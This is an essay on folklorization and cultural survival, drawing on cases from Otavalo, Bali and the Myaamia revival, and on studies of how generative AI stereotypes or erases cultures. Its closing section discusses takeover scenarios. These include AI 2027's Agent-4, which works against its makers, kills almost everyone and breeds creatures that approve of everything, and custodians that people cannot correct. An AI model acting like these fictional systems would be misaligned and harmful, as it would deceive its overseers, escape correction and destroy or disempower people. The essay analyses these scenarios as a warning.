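When McDowell arrived in 2005, his hosts had typed out a programme for his visit. It included seeing how older people ploughed with an ox and spending an afternoon on traditional beliefs. McDowell was dismayed that afternoon when the musician Luis Alberto Yamberla began reading beliefs aloud from a locally published book, in Spanish and then in Quichua.

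One belief was that dogs howl at night because they can see spirits. Yamberla said this was true, and his wife, Maruja, reminded him of the night he was walking home drunk at about one in the morning and a figure in a black cape and hat stopped him from climbing out of a creek bed. His punches missed until he remembered that you have to hit an evil spirit with your left hand. He acted out the struggle as he told the story, and pointed towards the creek, which the visitors had seen that day. Maruja followed with a story about a neighbour, and by then the couple had given up on the book.

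They had started from a belief about dogs, but McDowell also learned from the story where spirits live, what they look like and how to fight one. He thought the story mattered to the couple's marriage too, because such experiences had persuaded Yamberla to become a better husband. The book had prompted a living practice of storytelling without replacing it. The audience was still a family of foreign visitors, although the two families were linked as godparents. McDowell's better evidence is that he had seen Runa perform in the same way for one another.

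The compact discs that Runa bands sell to tourists also surprised him. He collected more than thirty, made between 1995 and 2005. Of about 129 songs, 45 per cent were in Quichua, 39 per cent in Spanish and 14 per cent in both. The covers, with their stone carvings and sepia photographs, seem designed for outsiders. But roughly a tenth of the songs urge listeners to live properly, and these borrow from a ceremonial way of speaking that Runa use to give one another moral advice and that few tourists could follow.

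A hit called "The Hangover" describes a young man who lies to his parents, gets drunk in Otavalo and perhaps fights some mestizos on the way home. In the last verse the singers tell listeners to be as strong as stone and find a good way of living. The CD booklet has the other verses in Quichua and Spanish but leaves out this one. McDowell wonders whether the band ran out of space or had two audiences in mind.

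Runa also listened to these songs, on pirated copies and a local radio station, and they still required live music at weddings and baptisms. The recordings grew out of this local practice. They may not be enough to keep Quichua in use, since McDowell also reports concern that many people under about twenty-five were giving it up.

Both episodes come from one fieldworker, who worked among friends and wrote about what surprised him. They refute the claim that display always corrupts a practice, but we can't infer from them how often a practice survives.

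### Sacred and profane dances in Bali

The number of foreigners visiting Bali each year rose from fewer than 30,000 in the late 1960s to about 300,000 by the early 1980s, because the Indonesian government had made the island its main tourist destination. In *Bali*, Michel Picard (2001) looks back on twenty years of studying what followed. The Balinese authorities had not chosen mass tourism, but they tried to shape it through a policy of "cultural tourism". Visitors would come for the island's ceremonies and dances and help pay for them.

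The authorities worried most that temple dances would be profaned if groups performed them for tourists. In March 1971 they held a two-day seminar to decide which dances tourists could see. Umeda (2007) reports in *Cultural Policy on Balinese Performing Arts* that the organizers invited performers, anthropologists, writers and religious figures.

They had trouble stating the question. Neither Balinese nor Indonesian had words for the contrast between sacred and profane, so the organizers borrowed *sakral* and *provan* from Latin by way of Dutch. Some participants then spoke of "sacred and profane dances" as a single kind of dance that was both. This fit their experience, since a dance at a temple ceremony could be both a necessary part of the rite and a show that people enjoyed. Balinese had no need to separate the two while they danced only for themselves.

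The seminar settled on three categories of dance: *wali* (sacred), *bebali* (ceremonial) and *balih-balihan* (for entertainment). In 1973 the governor banned performances of sacred arts for tourists. But the categories did not describe Balinese practice well, and Hobart (2007) says in *Rethinking Balinese Dance* that even the people who devised them now admit they do not work.

The categories spread anyway. When UNESCO listed nine Balinese dances as heritage in 2015, the list included three from each category, according to The Jakarta Post (2015). The tourism site Indonesia.travel now tells visitors that UNESCO classifies Balinese dance this way. This is a good example of Moser's *Rücklauf*, because a committee came up with the categories in response to a problem with tourists, and the site now presents them to tourists as a fact about Bali.

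Dances have also moved from the stage to the temple. Hobart writes that Swasti Wijaya Bandem, of the state arts academy, choreographed the temple dance Rejang Dewa in 1988, though many villagers swear it is primordial. Villages across the island now perform it at real rituals, so its recent origin doesn't make it a display.

The academy may have changed what people expect of a temple dance, though. In the village area where Hobart worked in the early 1970s, one ritual dance needed no training: the nearest youths were told to grab some spears and walk up and down three times. Meanwhile, a provincial commission, which villagers called the "art police", ran contests, checked recordings and licensed the groups that performed for tourists. Students from the academy also taught its pieces in villages. Umeda says performers who wanted to win contests adopted the styles the government liked.

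Picard found that the authorities' idea of culture also changed. When they feared "cultural pollution", they meant desecrated temples, weaker community ties and looser morals. By the time he began his research in 1978, they were celebrating a "cultural renaissance", meaning arts that could be shown and sold. More dance performances would count as a renaissance in this sense even if everything they had feared had happened.

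He concluded that tourism had convinced the Balinese that they "had a culture", something precious that they could lose. In his view, tourism had neither polluted that culture nor revived it. In an earlier book, also called *Bali* (1996), he suggests that they came to see their culture as a heritage to protect only after they saw it as capital. This resembles Hafstein's second sense of folklorization, in which people learn to look at their own lives as a folklorist would.

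Picard's evidence for this comes mainly from officials and others who could speak publicly for Bali, and he wondered whether their talk of cultural tourism was addressed to anyone but themselves. A woman taking offerings to her temple may be thinking about the gods or her family rather than Balinese culture. Picard also mentions a poll of *Bali Post* readers, in which 60 per cent took the growing number of tourists as the best proof that Bali was still authentic, while the other 40 per cent thought tourists were eroding Balinese identity. Newspaper readers are a wider group than officials, but these readers had just been following a public quarrel about the subject.

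Balinese practices therefore survived, but with large changes. Critics in the Balinese press complained that people were making ceremonies more spectacular to attract tourists rather than to please the gods. Even if the critics were right, the ceremonies were still taking place, and Balinese people were still arguing over what they were for.

### The return of the Myaamia language

The Miami, who call themselves Myaamia, lived around what is now Indiana until the United States removed many of them west in the 1840s. Their descendants live mainly in Indiana and Oklahoma. Baldwin (2026) describes visiting both communities in the early 1990s, after finding typed lists of Myaamia words among his grandfather's possessions. He learned that the last speakers had died by the early 1960s. Some elders alive in the 1970s had known some of the language, but nobody is sure how much.

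Only written records of the Miami language remained. The Language Conservancy's *The Last, First Miami Speakers* traces the earliest to French Jesuits, who compiled dictionaries and translated texts about three hundred years ago to convert people to Christianity. According to Toll's *We're Living People with The Past*, David Costa began studying the language in the late 1980s as a graduate student at Berkeley. He found far more material than the community had known about.

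Baldwin started using the language at home before scholars had worked most of it out. Smithsonian Magazine reports that he taught his children greetings and the names of animals from word lists taped up around the house. He struggled with pronunciation and grammar, and Costa's research helped. The family's home teaching lasted eighteen years, according to the biography in *Keynote Speech*.

In 2001 tribal leaders approached Miami University in Ohio, which is named after the tribe, and together they set up what became the Myaamia Center. Its researchers find old manuscripts, transcribe and translate them, analyse the words and add them to a database. The first version of the database dates from 2012 (Baldwin, Costa and Troy, *Myaamiaataweenki eekincikoonihkiinki eeyoonki aapisaataweenki*, 2016). By 2024 it had reached 100,000 entries, after more than thirty years of research (Myaamia Center,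 *The Miami Awakening*, 2024). The centre also produces an online dictionary, children's materials and school curricula (The World, 2016).

It is harder to say how many people have learned the language. Khare, in *Language revitalization*, a personal page by a former intern with the tribe, gives a figure of more than 100 speakers today, compared with no fluent speakers by the 1990s. Khare doesn't explain how well someone has to speak to be counted, so the figure could include both people who know only greetings and people who can argue in the language. The Myaamia Center, in *How We Revitalize the Myaamia Language* (2025), says the true measure of success is whether people speak the language throughout the community, and it does not treat the size of the database as success.

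Some of the language is probably gone for good. A missionary had reason to write down the words for sin and baptism, but less reason to record how parents teased a toddler. His spelling is a poor guide to the rhythm of a sentence. Linguists can work out a doubtful vowel by comparing related languages, but they can't recover a family's jokes that way. No one who grew up among fluent speakers is left to tell a learner when a correct sentence sounds unnatural.

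There is therefore some truth in calling modern Myaamia a new language made from old parts, but, as with the constructivist objection, it doesn't follow that its learners have only a display. Children have learned Myaamia from a parent, and speakers can name things no Jesuit had seen. The language has fewer uses than it once did, since speakers today can get through any ordinary day in English, but it still lets them address one another as Myaamia in a way that English does not.

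Other communities have taken up the method. Miami University (2018) reports that about forty people came to a two-week workshop to study records of fourteen languages and cultures. According to the Associated Press' *Center in OH boosts reclaiming of tribe’s language*, linguists regard the work of the tribe and the university as a model. But a community can use the method only if someone wrote down or recorded its language in enough detail.

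### What these cases have in common

Three conditions seem to matter: some people claim the practice as theirs, they have authority over it, and it is also practiced outside the display. All three cases turned out fairly well, so they can't show by themselves that these conditions matter, and it helps to compare them with cases that went worse.

The Myaamia case is the best evidence that a practice returns only if people claim it as their own. Jesuit dictionaries survived for centuries but produced no new speakers until Miami people wanted to speak the language themselves. Even a perfect grammar from Costa would not have created speakers on its own. But claiming a practice is not enough to keep it alive. The Crow never stopped regarding counting coup as theirs, and Icelanders are proud of a style of wrestling that few of them practise. In Bali, people may have become more attached to the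 idea of Balinese culture while the authorities were narrowing it to the arts.

The communities clearly have authority in two of the cases. Indigenous people now run most of the business of displaying Otavalo's culture, which mestizo elites used to control, and the Miami Tribe went to the university with its own plans. Performers' authority is less clear in Bali. The provincial commission began in 1966, with army officers among its sponsors, just after a massacre of suspected communists that killed many performers. Its members decided who could dance for tourists and which recordings people could sell. Balinese dance survived anyway, which suggests that a practice can survive without its practitioners controlling every version of it.

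This is probably because the commission had much less control over what villages did in their own temples. People therefore need authority over the version they live by, but not over the version outsiders see. The two versions can be hard to keep separate, as the academy's influence on village dancing suggests. People can also regain authority after losing it, as they did with the Alarde.

The practices in Otavalo and Bali survived because they also had uses outside the display. If tourists had stopped buying CDs, Runa musicians would still have had weddings to play at, and Balinese temples would still have needed dances. In Doolin, by contrast, the musicians kept control of their sessions, but the dancing faded once visitors had filled the pubs.

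Myaamia had no such life for about thirty years, so a language can return without meeting this condition at the start. Its speakers needed good records instead, and then had to build a life for the language outside them. Baldwin's household was a small beginning. If the tribe had produced only a database and a yearly recital, its language would have been well documented but used only for display.

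### What anyone owes a fading culture

Suppose young Runa keep giving up Quichua until nobody speaks it. We might regret this without thinking anyone should have stopped them. Philosophers disagree about what a government, or anyone else with power over a culture, should do in such a case.

In "Struggles for Recognition in the Democratic Constitutional State" (1994), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas replied to Charles Taylor, who had defended Quebec's efforts to ensure that it would still have French speakers in future generations. Quebec's laws kept most French-speaking and immigrant families from sending their children to English-language public schools.

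Habermas denied that anyone can conserve a culture as biologists conserve a species. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A tradition continues only if the people who grow up in it find it convincing enough to take up and carry on.
2. They can be convinced in this way only if they are free to examine the tradition and reject it.
3. A state that guaranteed the tradition's survival would have to take away this freedom.
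4. The state can therefore make it possible for a culture to continue, but can't guarantee that it will.

A zoo can breed condors because their survival doesn't depend on what they believe. A government could force people to keep performing a rite, but on Habermas's view this would not preserve the tradition, because the participants could no longer accept it as their own.

Taylor has a good reply about children. A child can't accept or reject a language she never learned, and every school has to teach in some language before its pupils are old enough to choose, so requiring French lessons may add to a child's later freedom. The reply is much weaker as a defence of telling adults how to live.

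Jeremy Waldron was more doubtful that people need a culture of their own. In "Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative" (1992), he described a man of Irish descent in San Francisco who learns Spanish, eats Chinese food, listens to Verdi and practises Buddhist meditation. Waldron argued that such a person needs cultural materials to make a life, but that these don't all have to come from one community.

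Waldron also argued that protecting a culture from change makes it artificial, because cultures grow, mix and sometimes wither as circumstances change. People who set out to preserve a culture usually pick a favourite snapshot of it and insist that it last regardless of circumstances. This criticism fits a plan Picard describes, in which Balinese authorities proposed to keep some especially picturesque villages in their traditional state for tourists. Residents who had come to prefer tiles might still keep thatched roofs because visitors liked them.

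The criticism fits the Myaamia revival badly. Baldwin and his colleagues brought the language into modern family homes and were not stopping anyone from changing. Waldron could not object to people choosing to learn it. He would deny only that they need Myaamia in particular to live well, or that such a need would give them a claim on other people's help.

Will Kymlicka thought they could have such a claim. In *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989), he distinguished the existence of a culture from its character at a given moment. The character of French Quebec's culture changed enormously in the 1960s, as the Catholic Church lost much of its hold on schools, politics and family life, but there was still a French-speaking society in which people made their choices.

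Kymlicka wanted to protect the existence of such a society because people need a familiar language and set of institutions to understand their options. A minority can lose these through no choice of its own when a majority outvotes it or buys up its land. Fairness may then require special rights to language or land. He did not want to protect the culture's character from change by its own members, because that would take away the choices the protection was meant to secure.

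Waldron, Kymlicka and Habermas would all object to a ministry that forced people to keep up their grandparents' customs, but they disagree about how much help a minority can demand. Waldron thinks the need for one's own culture is exaggerated, while Kymlicka thinks it can justify limits on what outsiders may do, such as buying a minority's land. Habermas accepts that equal citizens may need public support for their ways of life, but he rejects trying to ensure that a culture survives regardless of what its members choose.

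Kymlicka's distinction is hard to apply to the Runa. Giving up a festival would change the character of their culture, but giving up Quichua may end the setting that Kymlicka wanted to protect. This could happen through thousands of free decisions, without anyone deciding to end it. Kymlicka would have to either accept this as a proper way for the culture's existence to end or limit members' choices to prevent it. Accepting it fits the rest of his view much better.

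People who freely drop a practice are using their authority over it for the last time. If a custodian won't let them change or drop it, they have already lost that authority, even though they may still perform every step and the practice may look better preserved than one that was allowed to fade.

People give up many practices only partly by choice. A Runa teenager may stop speaking Quichua because she finds Spanish more useful, or because a teacher mocked her accent. The Miami lost their language after a government had moved many of them off their land, so the fact that no one was speaking it in 1970 doesn't show that the community had rejected it. To judge whether people are freely giving something up, we should ask whether they could have kept it without unfair losses of land, work or safety.

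Parents may freely choose to stop using a language, but their children, who had no part in that choice, then can't easily learn it. Good records reduce this problem without forcing anyone to continue a practice. Baldwin's children, for example, could hardly have learned Myaamia without the dictionaries. A custodian can reasonably owe a fading culture records that its descendants can use, and fair conditions for anyone who wants to continue it, without having to ensure that it survives.

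## What present AI systems do with cultural forms

Baldwin's children learned Myaamia from records that missionaries had made for their own reasons. Generative AI systems, which produce text, images or music after training on huge collections of human work, also depend on what people happened to record. If most pictures of a city come from outsiders, a system may learn mainly what outsiders notice. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have worked with people who know particular places and crafts to check what these systems produce about them.

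### A street in Shanghai

Shanghai opened to foreign trade in 1843, and over the next century its builders mixed Chinese and Western architecture into a local style known as Haipai. In *From Remembering to Shaping*, Yang, Nah and colleagues (2026) asked eighteen people who had spent at least three years in the city to build a street in its central district, as they imagined it, in virtual reality. They worked in pairs and had eighty minutes. They described each object aloud, and a researcher typed in the description. An image model, FLUX.1-dev, then made a picture, and a second model, Hunyuan3D, turned the picture into a three-dimensional object that the pair could move, stretch and walk around.

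One participant asked for a building that combined Chinese and Western styles, with a street lamp giving off warm yellow light. The model produced exaggerated upturned roof brackets, lanterns and a lot of red. She called the result "too Western" and said it looked like "a building from the underworld". A building covered in Chinese ornament could seem Western to her because it matched a foreigner's idea of China. Yang and colleagues describe such results as "Chinatown" aesthetics, and say they appeared even when participants kept adding detail to their requests. This participant came from Russia, and only two of the eighteen gave Shanghai as their hometown, so these are mostly the judgments of people who had moved to the city.

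In this case the model got the look of Haipai wrong as well as losing its meaning, whereas folklorization keeps the look. An outsider would have recognized the building as Chinese, but a resident could not recognize it as Shanghai. Bendix described people choosing attractive parts of a culture to stand for the whole, but nobody chose the lanterns here. The model presumably produced them because they are common in pictures labelled "Chinese".

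Another failure was closer to folklorization. The model could make a convincing brick wall but had trouble with the feel of a lane, which Yang and colleagues describe as "oppressive yet warm". One pair generated a breakfast shop and added the big steamer that one of them remembered always being at the entrance. The street still felt too spacious, so he dragged the buildings closer together until his partner said it felt like the crowded lanes she remembered.

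Sometimes the model led people away from what they remembered. One pair asked for a building with a cat-shaped neon sign and got only the sign, but they liked it and made neon the theme of their street. Another pair rebuilt a narrow street from memory, found it oppressive, widened it and began planning a plaza. Yang and colleagues worry that in both cases the tool began to shape the memory. The second case seems less worrying, since the pair chose to change the street because they disliked it.

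The researchers had also prepared a small add-on that adjusted the image model, FLUX, using 312 pictures of Haipai buildings. Two participants who had complained that their results didn't look like Shanghai switched to it, asked for a red restaurant, and were happy with the old-fashioned two-storey building they got. But using the add-on was optional, so the study was not a controlled comparison. The researchers chose the pictures, and most of the participants were young, so elderly residents might have objected to the restaurant as well. FLUX dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better without an add-on.

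### Lacquer patterns and Mughal miniatures

Artisans may have more to lose than residents recreating a street, because making patterns is part of their work. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LacAIDes*, tested a tool for Chinese lacquerware, which artisans make by coating objects with tree sap and decorating them. The tool generates traditional-looking patterns that also work as electronic circuits, so a lacquered object can, for example, respond to pressure. The researchers had adjusted its image model with 946 patterns that three experienced artisans had checked.

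Participants spent a month making lacquerware by the traditional process, under an expert craftsman, and then designing circuits with the tool. Of 34 recruits, 14 finished, including three artisans. They gave the tool 78 out of 100 for usability and 81 for supporting creativity. The study had no control group, and the 20 people who left might have given lower scores. The description of the participants is also puzzling, because it lists all 14 as aged 18 to 22 but the artisans as having ten years' experience on average.

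One artisan pointed out that the system doesn't have intentions as people do, and asked what would happen if it produced images that violated the "cultural essence" of the craft. The lack of intentions doesn't have to matter, because a stencil has none either, and an artisan who knows what a pattern means can reject a bad one. The danger is greater if the only person checking is a student who doesn't know what the pattern should mean.

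Another artisan said that designing the pattern "means a lot" in the traditional process because artisans put so much into it, and wondered whether AI would replace that work. On MacIntyre's account, designing a pattern well could be one of the goods internal to lacquer-making. A tool that always produced perfect patterns could then deprive the artisan of that good, even if the finished bowl looked the same.

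The artisans also found the tool useful. One liked previewing patterns with it, because repeatedly revising a design on the lacquer itself is hard. Another was pleased to use new technology without giving up his traditional way of working. In both cases, the artisan still made the decisions.

*Beyond Bias* (Prasad, Singh and Simmons, 2026) describes a larger project that the company Gooey.AI and Goethe-Institut India launched in March 2025. More than 200 people took part in nine workshops and ran image and video generators over 1,600 times. When they asked for Mughal miniatures, small, detailed paintings associated with the courts of India's Mughal emperors, they often got a generic royal court with a symmetrical palace and decorative clothes. Participants found that the images lacked the crowded storytelling and layers of symbolism. Requests for embroidery and folk art from particular regions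 tended to produce generalized "craft" imagery.

Participants then adjusted the models using pictures they had collected themselves. Some produced miniatures of women riding bicycles or protesting in New Delhi. Using an old form for a new subject can be a sign that the practice is still living, as with Rembrandt's portraits, but no one had to learn to paint to make these pictures.

One of the three authors works for Gooey.AI, which made the tools. The paper doesn't report how often the ordinary models failed or describe any test in which people judged the pictures without knowing which model made them. It is good evidence that knowledgeable people noticed a problem, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

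### Stereotypes and absences

A stereotyped miniature at least reminds people that miniatures exist, but an AI system can also leave a culture out. Researchers call this kind of harm "erasure", and they have used the word loosely. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, reviewed nine papers on erasure in language technology and proposed that anyone who claims to have found it should specify six things:

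- the target, meaning who or what the system erases;
- the object of analysis, such as a summary or an answer;
- the background conditions, meaning past patterns, often unjust ones, that the system should not repeat;
- the base knowledge that the output ought to reflect;
- an alternative output that would repeat those patterns less;
- the de-emphasis, meaning how the actual output plays down the target compared with the alternative.

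The main example is a news summary saying that a man died in an "officer-involved shooting". A better summary would say that police officers shot and killed him. The target is the role of the police, and the background condition is a media habit of obscuring that role. If the original article didn't say who fired, it would be unfair to blame the summary for leaving it out.

Liu and colleagues treat stereotyping as a separate harm that often accompanies erasure, because a stereotype of a group hides the differences within it. The "Chinatown" building showed a culture as a stereotype. Their review also includes an example of a culture being left out, from a 2025 paper by Mollema. In the traditional thought of the Akan, a people of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, a person has an *okra* (roughly, a soul), a *sunsum* (a spirit or personality), *mogya* (blood, which comes from the mother) and *ntoro*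 (a spiritual inheritance from the father). Mollema writes that ChatGPT will not mention any of these if you ask it "What gives life to the body?", because Western biology, Christianity and popular culture dominate its answers.

A model could explain *okra* perfectly when asked about it by name and still never mention it otherwise. An exam on Akan culture would not reveal that omission. The passage that Liu and colleagues quote doesn't give the number of times Mollema tried the question, and newer versions may answer differently, but explaining a concept on request is still different from mentioning it unprompted.

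It is harder to say what the model should do instead. Mollema doesn't think it should give the Akan answer by default, and it can't list every people's idea of a person. Adding a sentence about the Akan might only replace an omission with a stereotype. A better answer would probably depend on who was asking and why. The ministry in Malawi had a similar difficulty, since it could nominate a dance but not respect for elders. *Okra* is also hard to put on display, because people use it to think about other things.

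Rida Qadri and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, distinguish omission, where a culture doesn't appear at all, from simplification, where a model gives a one-dimensional view of it. To study simplification, they had language models describe cities around the world and compared how much of each description was about culture and how much was about the economy. The models tended to present cities in richer countries as places of culture and cities in poorer ones as places of economic potential. To study omission, they asked for travel recommendations for people interested in culture and checked how often each country came up.

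Liu and colleagues observe that this study doesn't spell out a better alternative, and infer that it would be equal attention to culture everywhere. But equal attention could also bring a description closer to a folk display, for example if an account of Lagos added culture by replacing the city's banks and ports with festivals.

Language models can also remove the recognizable features of a culture from a text while keeping most of the content. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) examined 22,350 outputs based on texts in varieties of English from around the world. The models removed about 10 per cent of the cultural markers, usually with little change in meaning. Honorifics, polite formulas and words that express relationships were erased 1.9 times as much as individual vocabulary items. This is nearly the reverse of folklorization, but it can have a similar result. A letter to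 an elder may keep all its facts but lose the respect it was written to show. Asking the models to preserve the markers reduced the loss by 29 per cent.

### What thick evaluation asks

Most tests of cultural knowledge are closer to an exam on Akan culture than to Mollema's question. They check whether a model can recognize a garment or produce a picture of the right building. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri et al., 2025) calls these evaluations "thin" because they cover what is visible in an image but not necessarily the social signals it sends. The word recalls the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's "thick description". Geertz borrowed an example of two boys whose eyelids move in exactly the same way, so that a camera would record no difference, although one is twitching and the other is winking at a friend.

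Suppose a model draws a South Asian wedding. A recognition test checks whether the bride is wearing a sari. In a thick evaluation, people from the community would consider whether a bride of that region and class would wear that sari, how wealthy the room makes the family seem, and whether the picture makes them look quaint. The paper's approach was developed with South Asian communities, and its standard is their own sense of appropriate representation. The evaluators discuss and interpret the pictures, so the result can't be only a score.

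This partly answers the question of who is competent to judge, but the people consulted may disagree. Two participants in Shanghai disagreed about whether the real city was its old alleys or its modern towers, and settled on a high-rise with traditional elements. A thick evaluation could record such a disagreement, which a test with one correct answer would hide. But a picture of a wedding that satisfied everyone in the community would still be a display, and their approval of it would not show whether people there still marry that way.

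### Songs for reconciliation in Mali

People can also use a flawed system for something they care about. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Musical Heritage and the Construction of Peace Narratives* (Coulibaly, Ly and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day workshop in Mali where thirty people made songs about peace between the country's communities. Ten represented ministries, five were students of traditional music, and the others came from the National Youth Council and women's organizations. They used ChatGPT and Gemini for lyrics in several national languages and Suno, a music generator, for the songs.

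Early requests such as "African music with drums" produced stereotypes. Participants learned to specify, for example, a melody on the kora (a kind of harp) over a repeated pattern on the balafon (a kind of xylophone) at 125 beats a minute. Each of the twelve finished songs took eight to twelve attempts. Wrong instruments were the most common reason for rejecting a version. One song combined five languages. Organizers promoted the songs during a national reconciliation week in 2025.

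Some limits remained however participants worded their requests. When they asked for an imzad, the one-stringed fiddle of the Tuareg, they often got a violin. The software's filters also flagged or suppressed the word "Niger", the name of Mali's main river.

In a survey, about 85 per cent of respondents thought the songs authentically reflected Malian musical heritage, but only thirteen people responded, and they were judging songs their own group had just made. Coulibaly and colleagues acknowledge that the good results could be due to the excitement of a new technology, attention from institutions, or bringing such different people together. They call for studies with controls, such as a group that makes music together without AI.

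The workshop is decent evidence that people can steer these tools away from stereotypes when they know what they want and can reject output that doesn't fit. It is weaker evidence about the survival of Malian music, because nobody had to play a kora to make the songs. The participants may have been starting a new songwriting practice that used the sounds of an older musical one. They also asked how the people who hold those musical traditions would be paid.

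There is also some encouraging evidence about audiences. *Gen-Diaolou* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system about the fortified towers of Kaiping, in southern China, which were built with emigrants' money. In a museum study with 26 people, the system seemed to improve visitors' understanding of how the towers had changed over time. One expert interviewed beforehand had warned that AI images of the towers were often inaccurate, and the researchers designed the system with that in mind. The visitors benefited, but the study did not measure any effect on the people of Kaiping.

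### Effects on practitioners

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professional artists for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. Most were strongly opposed to using generative AI, and some felt pressure to use it from clients, bosses or other artists. They overwhelmingly reported bad effects on their workplaces, including more stress and fewer job opportunities. Artists who dislike AI may blame it for work they lost for other reasons, and the survey was not about heritage crafts. The pressure from clients is still relevant, because it could make artists lose the kind of control that Doolin's musicians mostly kept.

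Yang and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in which AI writing suggestions led Indian participants to write in a more Western style. This is an effect on what people do, but the experiment doesn't show whether participants kept writing that way without the suggestions.

The studies in Shanghai, China's lacquer workshops, India and Mali show what AI systems produced and what people thought of it, but none shows that any practice declined as a result. Lacquer workshops were already short of skilled artisans because lacquerware is slow and expensive to make, so a further decline would not by itself show that AI was responsible. Researchers would need to follow workshops that use AI tools and similar ones that don't, and record how many apprentices stay and who designs the patterns.

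The studies also don't show what a far more capable system would do. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers should study the training of AI models, says the field lacks systematic ways to measure which cultures are most prone to erasure or distortion, or how the harm changes as models get larger. Training on more pictures of Shanghai might well get rid of the "Chinatown" buildings. A model that drew the lanes perfectly would solve the problem participants complained about, but the real lanes might still be empty.

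## Whether an AI could preserve human culture as a display

Suppose an AI system far more capable than any person controlled Shanghai and had the goal of preserving its old lanes. It might keep a perfect model of the lanes after everybody had died. It might keep residents there and have them steam buns in the same doorway every morning, because the lanes used to have breakfast shops. Or it might protect the residents from fire and flood and let them pull the lanes down if they preferred towers.

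What museums, ministries and tourist boards have done to cultures bears mainly on the residents who have to keep steaming buns.

### Three outcomes

Records or imitations of human culture could remain after all the people had gone. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes something similar, a "Disneyland without children", where a society is full of marvellous technology but nobody is conscious, so nobody benefits from it. Bostrom was worried about the absence of consciousness, so his concern would not apply to a world of happy, conscious machines without humans. Human culture could still survive there only as a record or an imitation.

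In a 2023 parable by Nate Soares, an AI burns every human for fuel and fills galaxies with puppet shows, in which vaguely human-shaped figures dance in ways that satisfy drives the AI picked up in training. The puppets hardly ever repeat themselves, but nobody is watching, and the AI itself feels nothing. The parable appears in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

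In a human display, people survive and perform recognizable forms of their culture but have no authority over those forms. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful test for whether such a loss is permanent: people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. They could still have formal authority after losing that influence. For example, a town council might keep voting on the date of a festival when an AI had already set the date. The people of Hondarribia were able to recover the Alarde when the dictatorship ended, so their loss was not permanent.

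Under protected freedom, an AI keeps people safe while they run their own practices, which they can change or abandon. They don't have to run everything else. People often delegate decisions and keep the power to change the rules, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on an online forum, predicts that humanity will probably survive with a good quality of life but only a tiny share of the universe's matter. People in that position could still have full authority over their weddings while having no say over other galaxies, so permanent disempowerment in this sense would not make their culture a display.

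### The creatures in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has two endings. In the "race" ending, a fictional company keeps using a system called Agent-4 despite signs that it is working against its makers. In 2030 a successor to Agent-4 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors.

In one ending of AI 2027, the Earth is eventually covered with laboratories and datacentres. Bioengineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves" sit in office-like rooms all day, looking at readouts of what is going on and excitedly approving of everything, because this satisfies some of the drives of an AI called Agent-4. A memory bank holds genomes and brain scans of humans and other animals.

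The AI 2027 ending belongs mainly with records and imitations, since the people are dead. AI 2027 jokes in a footnote that arguably only a few people died, because robots had copied the victims' brains for possible revival. But until somebody revives the victims, the scans are like a fiddle in a museum case. The ending is probably not Bostrom's Disneyland, a world without conscious beings, because its creatures can be excited and so may well be conscious.

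If the creatures counted as people, they would be a human display of human oversight. A manager's approval of a report matters because she could have rejected it, but the creatures seem to have been bred to approve, and nothing depends on whether they do. This goes further than folklorization usually does, because breeding could remove even the resentment that dancers may feel when a ministry takes over their dance.

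Human custodians tended to keep dances and costumes because they were attractive, so approval is an odd thing to preserve. Perhaps the AI's training rewarded it for work that looked good to people, and it developed a drive for the approval itself. This is a guess, because the scenario mentions only "some of Agent-4's drives".

A clearer example of humans as a display comes earlier in the same ending. By late 2029 robots do nearly all useful work, and many people perform "a charade of doing their job", with leaders still leading and managers still managing. These ordinary human beings have kept the form of their work but lost its function. But the AI is waiting until it can be sure of winning, not preserving offices for their own sake, and the charade lasts only months.

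Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that they are guessing what strategies systems smarter than themselves would use, and that they deliberately added concrete detail. The creatures are therefore an example of what could happen rather than evidence that it will.

### The argument from precedent

Someone who sees a warning in the history of folklorization could argue as follows:

1. A custodian keeps what it can recognize.
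2. The recognizable forms of a practice can be separated from its purpose and from its practitioners' authority.
3. A custodian that controls the conditions of life reshapes practices towards those forms.
4. The people it keeps cannot correct it.
5. An AI with that much control could therefore keep people performing the forms of their culture after the purposes and authority had gone.

Malawi's ministry could nominate a dance but not respect for elders, which supports the premise about recognition. But an AI that had read every ethnography could probably recognize respect for elders too, so the premise should be that a custodian keeps what it recognizes and values. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people campaign to save pandas while the giant earwig dies out almost unnoticed. Zoologists could recognize a giant earwig, but too few people cared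 about it. An AI's concern for humans might be just as selective. For example, it might breed people without music or loneliness, much as we might change a parasite so that it stopped hurting its host. Many people would be glad to lose loneliness, but they would also lose the experience that a great many songs are about.

The premise that a practice's form can be separated from its purpose has the best support. A Crow man at a fair could still make every movement of counting coup after it was no longer possible to count coup. But some forms are hard to perform without their purpose. A couple who marry in front of a festival crowd are still married, and nobody can improvise a quarrel in Myaamia without knowing the language. People also put purposes back, as Yamberla did when he stopped reading out beliefs and told his ghost story. A display may therefore not stay a display for long unless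 the custodian prevents this.

South Korea's rule about original forms is a precedent for reshaping a culture, because it gave pansori students good reason to copy their teachers. However, *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) suggests that attempts to control culture through AI may be "fundamentally limited", because humans and AI systems influence each other's culture in such complex ways. That seems plausible for a company that adjusts a chatbot hoping to change what people value. But a custodian that controlled everyone's food and housing would not need to predict how a culture would develop, because it could wait and stop whatever it disliked.

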